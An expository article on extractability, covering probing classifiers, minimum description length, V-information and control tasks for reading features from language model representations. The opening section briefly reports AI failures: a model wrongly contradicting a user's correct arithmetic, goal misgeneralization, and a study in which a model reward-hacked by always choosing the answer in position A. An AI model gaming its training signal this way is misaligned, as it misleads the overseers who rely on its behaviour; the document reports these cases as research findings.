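# Extractability as a joint property of feature, representation and probe

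## What extractability is and how it is measured

Extractability is how easily a classifier can read a property of an input from a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The property might be the language of a text, the grammatical role of a word or whether a claim is false. Most work on extractability concerns language models, and much of the interest in it comes from a problem in training them.

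Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell computer code from prose, but all the code examples are in Spanish and all the prose examples are in English. The classifier could fit this training set perfectly by checking either whether a passage contains code or which language it is in. The two rules give different answers only on Spanish prose and English code. The research write-up *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* opens with this case and reports that a language model trained on this data classified passages by language.

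Testing the classifier on more data of the same kind would not reveal that it had learned the wrong rule, so developers would like to know beforehand which rule a model will learn. In a less artificial example from the same write-up, a developer wants to detect sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users against the facts, but every available example involves a user who is obviously seeking approval. The resulting detector may pick out such users and miss sycophancy towards everyone else. Finished products show similar failures. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13. It answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Some cue in the phrasing had triggered a habit of contradicting the user. In Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, they could often trace such habits to an accidental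 pattern in the datasets used to turn the raw language model into an assistant.

A model that learns to pursue goals, and not merely to label inputs, can fail through goal misgeneralization, in which it stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles skilfully but navigates to the wrong place, and compares this to classifiers that rely on unreliable cues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and excludes cases where the system is unable to achieve the intended goal. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) gives a recent example in a language model. The correct answer to every training question was in position A, and the model learned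 to choose the answer in that position. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general condition as a lemma: if the training situations do not distinguish two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

Extractability might predict which of two rules a model learns when both fit the training data equally well. The model may tend to learn the rule whose cue is easier to read from its activations before training starts. Testing this idea requires some defined terms and a numerical measure of how easy a cue is to read.

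### Features, representations and probes

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) defines a feature as a function from inputs to labels. It returns 1 if a passage has a property, such as "is in Spanish" or "contains code", and 0 if it does not. The target feature determines the correct label, so in a code-detection task it is "contains code". A spurious feature, such as "is in Spanish" in this task, correlates with the target in the training data but may not elsewhere. Someone building a language detector from the same passages would call the language the target feature and the presence of code the spurious one.

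A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from those of the layer below. A representation is the vector of activations that the model computes for an input at a given layer. Because the model computes one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), a researcher who wants a single vector for a whole passage can average the token vectors or take the last one. These two methods give different representations.

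A model's weights determine its representation of an input. Developers first set those weights by pretraining the model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower task, such as telling code from prose. This changes the weights, so it generally changes the representations too, even though the text, the layer number and the model's name stay the same.

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a feature from a representation. Usually the researcher freezes the model and trains only the probe. The simplest common kind is linear. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, it computes

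$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$, training sets the weights $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. A more expressive probe puts one or more nonlinear layers in place of $W$. The set of classifiers that a probe may come from, for example all linear ones, is the probe family.

High accuracy means that the representation contains the information in a form the probe family can use. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, since the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it. Neither result shows what the model does with the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Extractability is therefore different from feature use. A model uses a feature if its outputs follow that feature on inputs that separate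 it from the others, as Spanish prose separates language from code.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of ease. Lovering and colleagues compare two features of a sentence: whether the word "dog" occurs in it, and whether "dog" occurs as the subject of the verb "run". A probe might predict both with high accuracy, yet the first is surely easier to detect. Accuracy doesn't measure effort, meaning how much training data the probe needed or how complicated it had to be. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) contrasts probes, which are meant to quantify the "easiness to decode", with ordinary classifiers, which are meant to perform well on real data. A definition of extractability must therefore include both how accurately a probe of a stated kind reads a feature from a stated representation and how much effort this takes.

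### Counting effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that combines the two. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations of $n$ inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. That number of bits is the minimum description length (MDL) of the labels given the representations. If the representations show a clear pattern that goes with the labels, Alice can use it to send a shorter message, so fewer bits mean higher extractability.

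By a standard result of information theory, if Alice and Bob share a classifier that gives probability $p$ to the correct label, an ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits to send that label. The label takes about 0.15 bits at $p = 0.9$, exactly 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, and about 3.3 bits at $p = 0.1$. Without a classifier, Alice has to treat all $K$ possible labels as equally likely and use $\log_2 K$ bits for each label she sends, which is the uniform rate.

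The difficulty is that Bob does not have a trained probe, and sending him one would cost bits too. The online code, also known as the prequential code, gets round this by having both of them train the same probe as they go. They agree in advance on the form of the probe, its random starting point and its training procedure, and they divide the data into blocks. Alice sends the labels of the first block at the uniform rate. Each of them then trains a probe on that block, and because they follow the same recipe they arrive at the same probe. Alice uses it to encode the second block. They train again on everything sent so far, she encodes the third block with the new probe, and so on to the end. If the blocks end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total length is

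$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j).$$

Here $h_j$ is the representation of the $j$-th input, $y_j$ is its label, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. The first term is the length of the uncompressed opening block. The rest is the sum of the probe's log losses on labels it had not yet trained on.

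Alice never sends any weights, yet Bob ends up with both the labels and a trained probe, so the message must also contain the information that determines the probe. The extra bits come from the early blocks, where predictions are still bad. Voita and Titov therefore subtract the code length of the labels under the final probe from the online code length, and interpret the difference as the description length of the model. For years this interpretation was plausible but unproven. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) then proved that when a network ends up fitting its training labels almost perfectly, the difference is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights.

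The length of the online code can also be understood through the probe's learning curve, which plots its loss on fresh examples against the number of examples it has trained on. The curve starts high and falls, quickly if the feature is easy. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that if Alice sends labels one at a time, the expected code length is the area under this curve from zero to $n$. Sending labels in blocks replaces the smooth curve with steps. A probe can get a small area by learning fast or by ending at a very low loss, and the two cases can't be told apart from the area alone. The code length can even exceed the uniform rate, as Lovering and colleagues found for some of their features, because a probe that overfits a small early block makes confident mistakes on the next one.

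Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, charges for the probe openly. It belongs to the older family of two-part codes, in which Alice first sends the weights of a probe and then the labels encoded with it. Sending every weight to full precision would be absurdly expensive, so the variational code replaces each weight with a distribution of possible values. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over weights, training finds a distribution $\beta$ that suits the data, and the length is

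$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_j \mid h_j).$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training had to move the weights from the prior, and it gives the number of bits needed to send the probe. The second is the expected number of bits needed to send the labels. A weight that can vary widely without harming predictions takes few bits, since Alice need not specify it precisely. With a suitable prior, training also prunes unneeded neurons, so the researcher can inspect how large a probe the feature required. This method needs a more complicated probe and loss function than the online code, which works with an ordinary probe. The two methods broadly agreed in Voita and Titov's experiments. Most of the evidence on competing features uses the online code. *Preliminary Insights in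 Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies it to a model of time series and reduces the computation by continuing to update one probe on a mixture of new and old examples.

### From two code lengths to one ratio

To compare language with code, a researcher needs examples in which the two features come apart. In the original training set they have identical labels, so any probe for one is a probe for the other. Lovering and colleagues solve this by measuring each feature alone. For the spurious feature, the probe distinguishes inputs that have only that feature from inputs that have neither, here Spanish prose from English prose. For the target, it distinguishes English code from English prose. They then divide:

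$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{spurious})}{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{target})}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the target feature is easier to extract than the spurious one, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse. They hypothesize that a model with a higher ratio needs fewer counterexamples in its training data before it prefers the target feature.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice has 1,000 binary labels for each feature and sends them in blocks of 100, 100 and 800.

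| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits for language (spurious) | Bits for code (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing, uniform rate | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 50 | 95 |
| 201–1,000 | 200 labels | 80 | 480 |
| Total | | 230 | 675 |

The first row is the same for both features, since $100 \times \log_2 2 = 100$ whatever the labels mean. After 100 labels, the language probe needs 0.5 bits per label, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.71 on the right answer. After 200 labels, it needs 0.1 bits, or about 0.93. The code probe needs 0.95 bits per label after 100 labels, which is hardly better than chance, and 0.6 bits after 200, a typical probability of about 0.66. Sending either set of labels without a probe would take 1,000 bits, so both features are extractable to some degree. Relative extractability is 230/675, or 0.34, so the spurious feature, language,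 is much more extractable.

If the researcher had only 200 labels per feature, the totals would be 150 and 195 bits and the ratio would be 0.77, even though the features, the model, the probe and its predictions on those labels would be the same. Some of the difference comes from the opening block, which adds a fixed 100 bits to each total and so brings the ratio closer to 1 when the dataset is small. Leaving that block out of the full example gives 130/575, or 0.23.

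### What the number belongs to

"This feature is easy to extract" names one thing, the feature. The 0.34 depended on a good deal more: two features, the representation from which the probe read them, the probe and its training procedure, and the amount of data. It helps to write the code length with everything it depends on,

$$\mathrm{MDL}(f;\ \phi,\ A,\ n),$$

where $f$ is the feature, $\phi$ is the function that turns an input into a representation, $A$ is the probe together with the way it learns, and $n$ is the number of labels. The kind of data matters as well as the amount, since a probe that has trained on news articles may do badly on recipes. The usual sentence keeps $f$ and drops the rest.

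Dropping $n$ can mislead, because changing it can reverse a comparison on real data. Whitney and colleagues measured how compactly a probe could encode parts of speech from each layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. With 461 examples, the lowest layer had the shortest code, at 885 against 1,009 for the layer above. With 474,838 examples, it had the longest, at about 92,400 against 52,600, because its loss levelled off at roughly twice that of the layer above. They compared representations for one feature, but the same reversal is mathematically possible between two features in one representation. Their remedy, surplus description length, counts only the loss above a chosen tolerance, so the total stops growing once the probe reaches that tolerance. With enough data to reach it, the result no longer depends on $n$. The researcher still has to choose the tolerance, and the result still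 depends on $A$, as they acknowledge.

Extractability is still well defined once we fix the four arguments, because the code length then varies only with some noise from the order of the examples and the probe's initialization. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, while relative claims, including how extractable a property is from a given representation, have become feasible. A common thread in several mistakes is applying a code length measured with one set of arguments to a case where one of them has changed.

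One mistake is to assume that a value measured in one model holds in another. Suppose a team measures 0.34 for "is in Spanish" in a small model and plans the training of a large one around that value. The feature is the same function of the text in both models, but $\phi$ is different, and the code length depends on what a probe can extract from $\phi$. The small model's value may predict the large model's well, but that is an empirical claim about the two models, which the first measurement cannot establish.

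The representation $\phi$ can also change within a single model, which is easier to miss. Lovering and colleagues consider only extractability "given the pre-trained representation", because they want to predict what fine-tuning will do, so their ratio describes the model before fine-tuning. Someone who quotes it as a description of the fine-tuned classifier has changed $\phi$ without noticing, and so has someone who finds a feature easy to read after fine-tuning and concludes that it was easy to read before.

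*DirectProbe* (2021) points out that the choice of classifier, the optimizer and the starting weights all influence the estimate of a representation's quality. A linear probe may do badly on a representation whose classes a curved boundary would separate cleanly. A large probe may learn the task from its own training data, which makes the representation appear to have structure it lacks. The word "probe" also covers very different procedures. Voita and Titov freeze the model and train a small classifier on top, whereas Lovering and colleagues compute their code lengths without freezing any parameters, so their "probe" is the entire network, which relearns its own representations as the blocks arrive. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply the online code to fine-tuning in the same way, and their definition includes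 the starting weights and the training algorithm. Description lengths from a linear probe on a frozen model and from full retraining are both in bits and both called MDL, but a difference between them could come entirely from the change of procedure.

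## Mathematical arguments that ease of extraction is relative

Code lengths depend on the probe partly because every real probe has limits. A perfect probe, which always makes the best prediction its input allows, would remove that dependence, along with almost everything that distinguishes one representation from another.

Shannon's information theory describes what a perfect probe could do. Let $T$ be the label of a feature and $R$ a representation. The entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits that an ideal code needs per label when the receiver has nothing else to go on, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the average when the receiver has the representation and knows the true probability of each label given it. The difference is the mutual information,

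$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

A yes-or-no feature that is true of half the inputs has an entropy of 1 bit. Its mutual information with the representation is also 1 bit if the representation fully determines the feature, and 0 if the two are independent.

By the data processing inequality, $I(T; g(R)) \le I(T;R)$ for any function $g$. Whatever someone can predict from $g(R)$, they can also predict from $R$ by computing $g$ first. If $g$ is invertible, they can also compute $R$ from $g(R)$, so the two quantities are equal.

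### What a perfect probe would find

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this inequality to BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on the whole sentence. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. BERT then has an inverse, and for a sentence $S$ the inequality gives

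$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S).$$

The two ends of the chain of inequalities are the same, so every term between them is equal. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar, or any other property, as the raw sentence does.

For a feature that is a function of the input, $H(T \mid S)$ is zero, so the mutual information is $H(T)$. For example, if "is in Spanish" and "has an even number of letters" are each true of half the passages in a collection, each feature carries 1 bit, both in the raw text and in every layer that gives different texts different representations. Once the collection is fixed, the value from the perfect probe depends only on the feature, but it measures how evenly the labels divide and doesn't show which features are easier to extract.

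The argument assumes that representations are unique. Pimentel and colleagues defended this assumption by noting that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so the probability that two sentences share a vector is zero, if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version for decoder-only transformers, language models that read from left to right. Their theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. For any two different prompts, the weight settings that give both the same last-token vector form a set of measure zero. Random initialization avoids that set with probability one, and they show that gradient descent does not lead into it. They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in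 each model they tested and found no collisions. They conclude that if a probe fails on such a model, missing information is not the reason.

Even when a representation contains the information, extracting it can take a lot of computation. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at all positions of one layer. On 20-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, it took 28 seconds on average. A version that tried candidate tokens in random order was just as accurate but took about 3,900 seconds. They left efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the problem as having one correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

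Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can. A probe's average log loss is never below $H(T \mid R)$, and the excess measures how far its predictions are from the true probabilities. Subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers who choose a simpler probe over a more accurate one are just choosing a worse estimate. For mutual information, there is no difference between learning the task and finding structure in the representation, so the usual worry that a large probe does the first instead of the second does not apply.

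Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how hard it is to separate the result from the probe. They trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT and from fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors determine the word, so in theory they must contain at least as much information as fastText's. Yet the estimated information was lower for BERT in six of the eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the probes having to learn from finite data. They granted that BERT might make grammar easier to extract without adding any information about it, but said they knew of no attempt to make "ease of extraction" precise, with one possible exception. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, since a network with a single hidden layer can represent almost any function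 if the layer is wide enough. They recommended a rigorous definition as the next step but did not attempt one.

### Information that a limited probe can use

The possible exception was Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They replace the perfect probe with the best probe in a stated family $\mathcal{V}$. Each member $f$ of the family takes an input $x$ and returns a probability distribution $f[x]$ over labels, and it can also make a prediction from an empty input, written $\varnothing$. The V-entropy of a label is the lowest average log loss that any member can achieve:

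$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big].$$

V-information is the reduction in loss that the input makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The family must also allow a probe to ignore its input and give the same prediction every time. Access to the input then can't make the best probe's predictions worse, so V-information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If it contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, V-information equals $R^2$, the share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance of the label.

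Xu and colleagues motivate the definition with the example of an army that has intercepted its opponent's encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But they contain almost no usable information for a family of ordinary text classifiers. Decrypting the messages greatly increases the usable information, although decryption is only a computation on data the army already had.

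The data processing inequality still holds for mutual information, which decryption leaves unchanged, but not for V-information. Let $t$ be the decryption. Applying a probe $g$ to $t(X)$ is the same as applying the composite $g \circ t$ to $X$, so processing the data gives the observer these composites as predictors. Usable information can rise only if the original family lacks some of them. Mutual information corresponds to the family of all functions, which contains every composite, so processing can never increase it. The family of linear probes contains its composites with linear maps, so rotating or stretching a representation cannot increase the information usable by linear probes, but a nonlinear layer can.

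Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in the brain in *Use and usability*, a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists think about representation. The signals leaving the retina already contain the identity of the object a person is looking at. A linear decoder can't read it from those signals, but the rest of the person's visual system can. They conclude that whether a format is usable always depends on what one assumes about the decoder.

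Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, obtain similar effects by limiting the observer's computing time. In one experiment, they trained transformers on pairs of rows from rule 30, a cellular automaton that repeatedly updates a row of binary cells according to each cell's neighbours. One row in each pair was eight updates later than the other. The model reached the lowest loss possible under Shannon's theory when the earlier row came first, but stayed above that limit when the later row came first. The total Shannon information is the same in both orders, but running the rule forwards is computationally much easier than undoing it.

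V-information drops the amount of data, $n$, from $\mathrm{MDL}(f;\phi,A,n)$ and replaces the probe and its training procedure, $A$, with the family $\mathcal{V}$. As the number of labels grows, the online code's length per label approaches the V-entropy, provided that training finds the best member of the family. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, note that nothing guarantees this for large language models. They used V-information to measure how much information product listings on the marketplace Etsy carry about an AI agent's decision to select a product. After ChatGPT's release, the listings gained 0.143 bits of information usable by a language model, while a study with human readers found little or no change in what people could use.

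### Two representations that reverse the ranking

A small example shows how much the choice of representation can matter. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. Suppose $a$ is $+1$ when a passage is in Spanish and $-1$ when it is in English, and $b$ is $+1$ when the passage contains code and $-1$ when it doesn't. Their product $ab$ is $+1$ for Spanish passages with code and English passages without it, and $-1$ otherwise.

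Representation $A$ is the pair $(a, b)$, and representation $B$ is the pair $(a, ab)$. Multiplying the second coordinate by the first turns $A$ into $B$, and doing it again turns $B$ back into $A$, because $a \times ab = a^2 b = b$. The two representations therefore contain the same information.

A linear probe computes a score $z = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + k$ from the two coordinates and turns it into a probability with the logistic function. Under $A$, the feature $b$ is the second coordinate. A large enough weight on that coordinate brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the V-information about $b$ is 1 bit.

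The feature $ab$ is another matter. For a label $y = \pm 1$, the log loss is $\log_2(1 + e^{-yz})$. With $y = ab$, the average of $yz$ over the four equally likely inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ab\,(w_1 a + w_2 b + k)\big] = w_1\,\mathbb{E}[b] + w_2\,\mathbb{E}[a] + k\,\mathbb{E}[ab] = 0,$$

whatever the weights. The loss is a convex function of $yz$, so its average is at least its value at the average, which is $\log_2(1 + e^0) = 1$ bit. Setting all the weights to zero achieves exactly that. The best linear probe does no better than guessing, and the V-information is 0. (Accuracy would give a different impression, since a straight line can put three of the four inputs on the correct side. The cost of confidence about the fourth cancels the gain.)

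Under $B$, the feature $ab$ is a coordinate, and $b$ is the product $r_1 r_2$, which no linear probe can use. A probe that can also use $r_1 r_2$ can extract both features from either representation.

| Representation | Probe | Bits about $a$ | Bits about $b$ | Bits about $ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A = (a, b)$ | linear | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $B = (a, ab)$ | linear | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $A = (a, b)$ | linear plus product | 1 | 1 | 1 |
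| $B = (a, ab)$ | linear plus product | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking $b$ and $ab$ by ease of extraction gives one order under $A$, the opposite order under $B$, and a tie with the more capable probe. If $b$ is the target feature and $ab$ the spurious one, relative extractability measured with a linear probe on plenty of data is far above 1 under $A$ and far below 1 under $B$, even though the features are the same in both cases.

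The tie holds for V-information but need not hold for code length. A probe that receives $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_1 r_2$ and treats them alike will learn $b$ and $ab$ equally fast, because the two representations supply the same three numbers in a different order. A small neural network can also represent the product, but it has to learn it from examples, while the other feature is already an input. The network would eventually extract 1 bit about each feature, but the code for the one that needs the product would typically be longer. A more capable probe can therefore remove a difference in V-information without removing the difference in code length.

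At least one real network comes very close to storing a product like this. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99% in the fourth layer. Ownership is the product of the stone's colour and whose turn it is, so knowing the turn is enough to convert colour into ownership or back. The network's activations resemble $B$, with the turn as $a$ and the colour as $b$. A researcher who tried only black and white might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a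 stated model, location in the model, feature and dataset.

### Can the task replace the probe?

If ease of extraction depends on the probe family, a researcher needs a reason for choosing one. Linear probes are convenient, but it is hard to justify setting the limit on probe complexity exactly there. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty with causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher looks for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, changes the activations, and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, they found perfect matches even in language models with random weights.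 Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly. Without that assumption, they see no principled way to trade the map's complexity against its accuracy.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, propose to define ease by the complexity of the task instead of the complexity of the probe. They model the probe as a Bayesian agent, meaning a family of predictors together with a prior distribution over their parameters $\theta$. The agent sees a dataset $\mathbf{d}_N$ of $N$ examples and updates its beliefs. The Bayesian mutual information is

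$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid \mathbf{d}_N) = H_\theta(T \mid \mathbf{d}_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, \mathbf{d}_N),$$

where each $H_\theta$ is the average log loss of the agent's predictions on fresh examples. With their choice of prior the quantity starts at zero, and the researcher watches how fast it rises as $N$ grows. An easy task needs few examples. Whereas the online code measures the area under a learning curve, this quantity measures how far the curve has fallen below a baseline after $N$ examples. It also settles at a finite value as the data grow. Pimentel and Cotterell show that the code length grows without limit, and so does surplus description length if its tolerance equals the labels' true entropy.

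The proposal has the advantage of making the amount of data part of the definition. It can also reflect the harm done when a representation misleads a probe that has little data. And it relies less on one hand-picked probe. In their experiments, Pimentel and Cotterell sampled probes with zero, one or two hidden layers and plotted the best results at each data size.

But ease still depends on more than the task, because the formula also contains the representation $R$, the agent's family and prior, and the dataset. The experiments show that the representation matters. In English part-of-speech tagging, information from random vectors, with one fixed vector per word, rose much more slowly as data increased than information from fastText's vectors, and only gradually came close to it. This happened even though the task, the probe family and the true mutual information were the same. On the harder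 task of labelling the grammatical relation between two words, vectors from BERT and similar models were worse than no input when data were scarce, while fastText already helped. With plenty of English data, BERT and similar models did better than fastText. Information about grammatical relations also rose more slowly than information about parts of speech. Pimentel and Cotterell suggest that the task may be inherently harder, or that the representations may encode the answer in a form that is harder to extract, but their curves cannot distinguish between these explanations.

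One could try to remove the dependence on data by letting $N$ grow without limit. They prove that the Bayesian mutual information then converges to Shannon's value under standard conditions if the agent's family includes the true distribution, and to V-information if it does not. Shannon's value for any feature of the input is the entropy of the feature's labels, as long as the representation keeps different inputs distinct. V-information still depends on the family and the representation. In the example with $a$ and $b$, a linear agent's information about $b$ converges to 1 bit under $A$ and to zero under $B$ as $N$ grows. For an agent that can use products, it converges to 1 bit under both, but a prior that favours small weights on the product makes the agent learn $b$ more slowly under $B$ than under $A$.

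One can also define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes the feature from the raw text. This is a version of Kolmogorov complexity, and it does not mention probes or representations. It depends on the programming language, but as Finzi and colleagues note, changing the language alters the complexity of every object by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. This constant is small relative to the complexity of very complex objects, but it may be larger than the difference in program length between two particular features. For example, $b$ is shorter to write than $ab$ in a language with a built-in command for $b$, but longer in a language with one for $ab$. A representation plays much the same role for a probe, because it determines which features are ready-made.

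Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A short program can decrypt a message by trying every key, so a feature of the hidden text may count as simple even though no practical probe could learn it. Apart from the choice of programming language, the measure would depend only on the feature, but it would poorly predict which features a network can learn easily.

### When a value carries over to another representation

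Ease of extraction measured on one representation sometimes holds on another. If an invertible linear map, with or without a constant shift, turns one representation into the other, every linear probe on either corresponds to a linear probe on the other. Each feature then has the same linear V-information in both, and the features rank in the same order. The ranking could change between $A$ and $B$ because the map from $A$ to $B$ involves a product and so is not linear.

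In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) turn this idea into a graded measure. They choose a family of maps, find the best one in each direction between two representations, and use the lower share of variance explained as the similarity score. Enlarging the family can never lower the score. For $A$ and $B$, the score is 0 if the family contains only rotations and reflections, 0.25 if it also allows uniform scaling, and 0.5 if it contains all linear maps, which recover $a$ but not the other coordinate. The score is 1 if the maps may also include products.

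They tested this on 58 trained image models, in 12,459 comparisons between layers, using the same three families: rotations and reflections, those plus scaling, and linear maps with a shift. Similarity was higher for larger families, consistent with the proof. Several popular similarity scores correspond to an implicit choice of family. Centered kernel alignment, for example, closely tracked the score for rotations and reflections with scaling ($R^2 = 0.937$), so a researcher who relies on it has in effect chosen an observer.

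The experiments also compared this score with a test of whether two layers support the same classification task equally well. When one layer could almost fully reconstruct the other, the two nearly always supported the task equally well. But layers that were equally good for the task often had low similarity. $A$ and $B$ are like this, since they match completely on $a$ and differ on $b$. So if two representations make one feature equally easy to extract, that is no reason to expect the same of another feature. Almudévar and Ortega tested only image models and compared layers only within the same broad type of architecture, so it is still unknown how similar the layers of different language models are by this measure.

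Two representations that match exactly up to a linear map can have the same V-information for a feature but different description lengths. If one stores the feature at a hundredth of the other's scale, an ideal linear probe can compensate with a weight a hundred times larger. But a probe trained by gradient descent from small weights may need many more steps to reach that weight, and a penalty on large weights may prevent it from doing so. The feature would then have a longer description length in the representation that stores it at the smaller scale.

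## Experiments that change the probe

If a researcher keeps the model, the layer and the feature fixed and changes only the probe, any change in the result comes from the probe. By 2019, probes had reached high accuracy on a wide range of grammatical properties. Experiments that change only the probe grew out of a worry that a large probe may simply have learned the task itself, so its high accuracy might reflect the probe more than the representation.

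### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) estimated how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained each kind of probe twice on the same vectors, once on a real task and once on a control task with arbitrary labels.

One real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". The control task randomly assigns one of the same 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary, keeping the tags about as frequent as in the real task. A word has the same tag in every sentence, so if "cat" is assigned "past-tense verb", it has that tag everywhere. Knowing the tag of "cat" doesn't help with "dog", so the probe has to memorize each word's tag separately. It can still succeed on new sentences, because most of their words also occurred in training. The best possible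 accuracy is roughly the share of test words that did.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first contextual layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

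The two probes score almost the same on the real task, 97.2 for the linear probe and 97.3 for the one with a hidden layer. On random tags, adding the hidden layer raises accuracy by more than 21 points. A probe that can memorize arbitrary tags this well could also memorize each word's usual part of speech, so its score on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo's representations are organized by grammar. The linear probe's score is better evidence, though that probe also memorized a good deal.

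Hewitt and Liang also tried to make the larger probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably help and lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. The probe with one hidden layer lost only 0.1 points of accuracy in tagging parts of speech, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Apparently, the probe had not needed most of the 1,000 units for tagging and could use them to memorize.

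A simple probe can also miss information that a representation contains. In a second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, as "cat" depends on "sat" in "the cat sat". The control task gave each vocabulary item one of three arbitrary rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, reached 89.0% on the real task with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. If so, a probe chosen only for its selectivity would miss that information.

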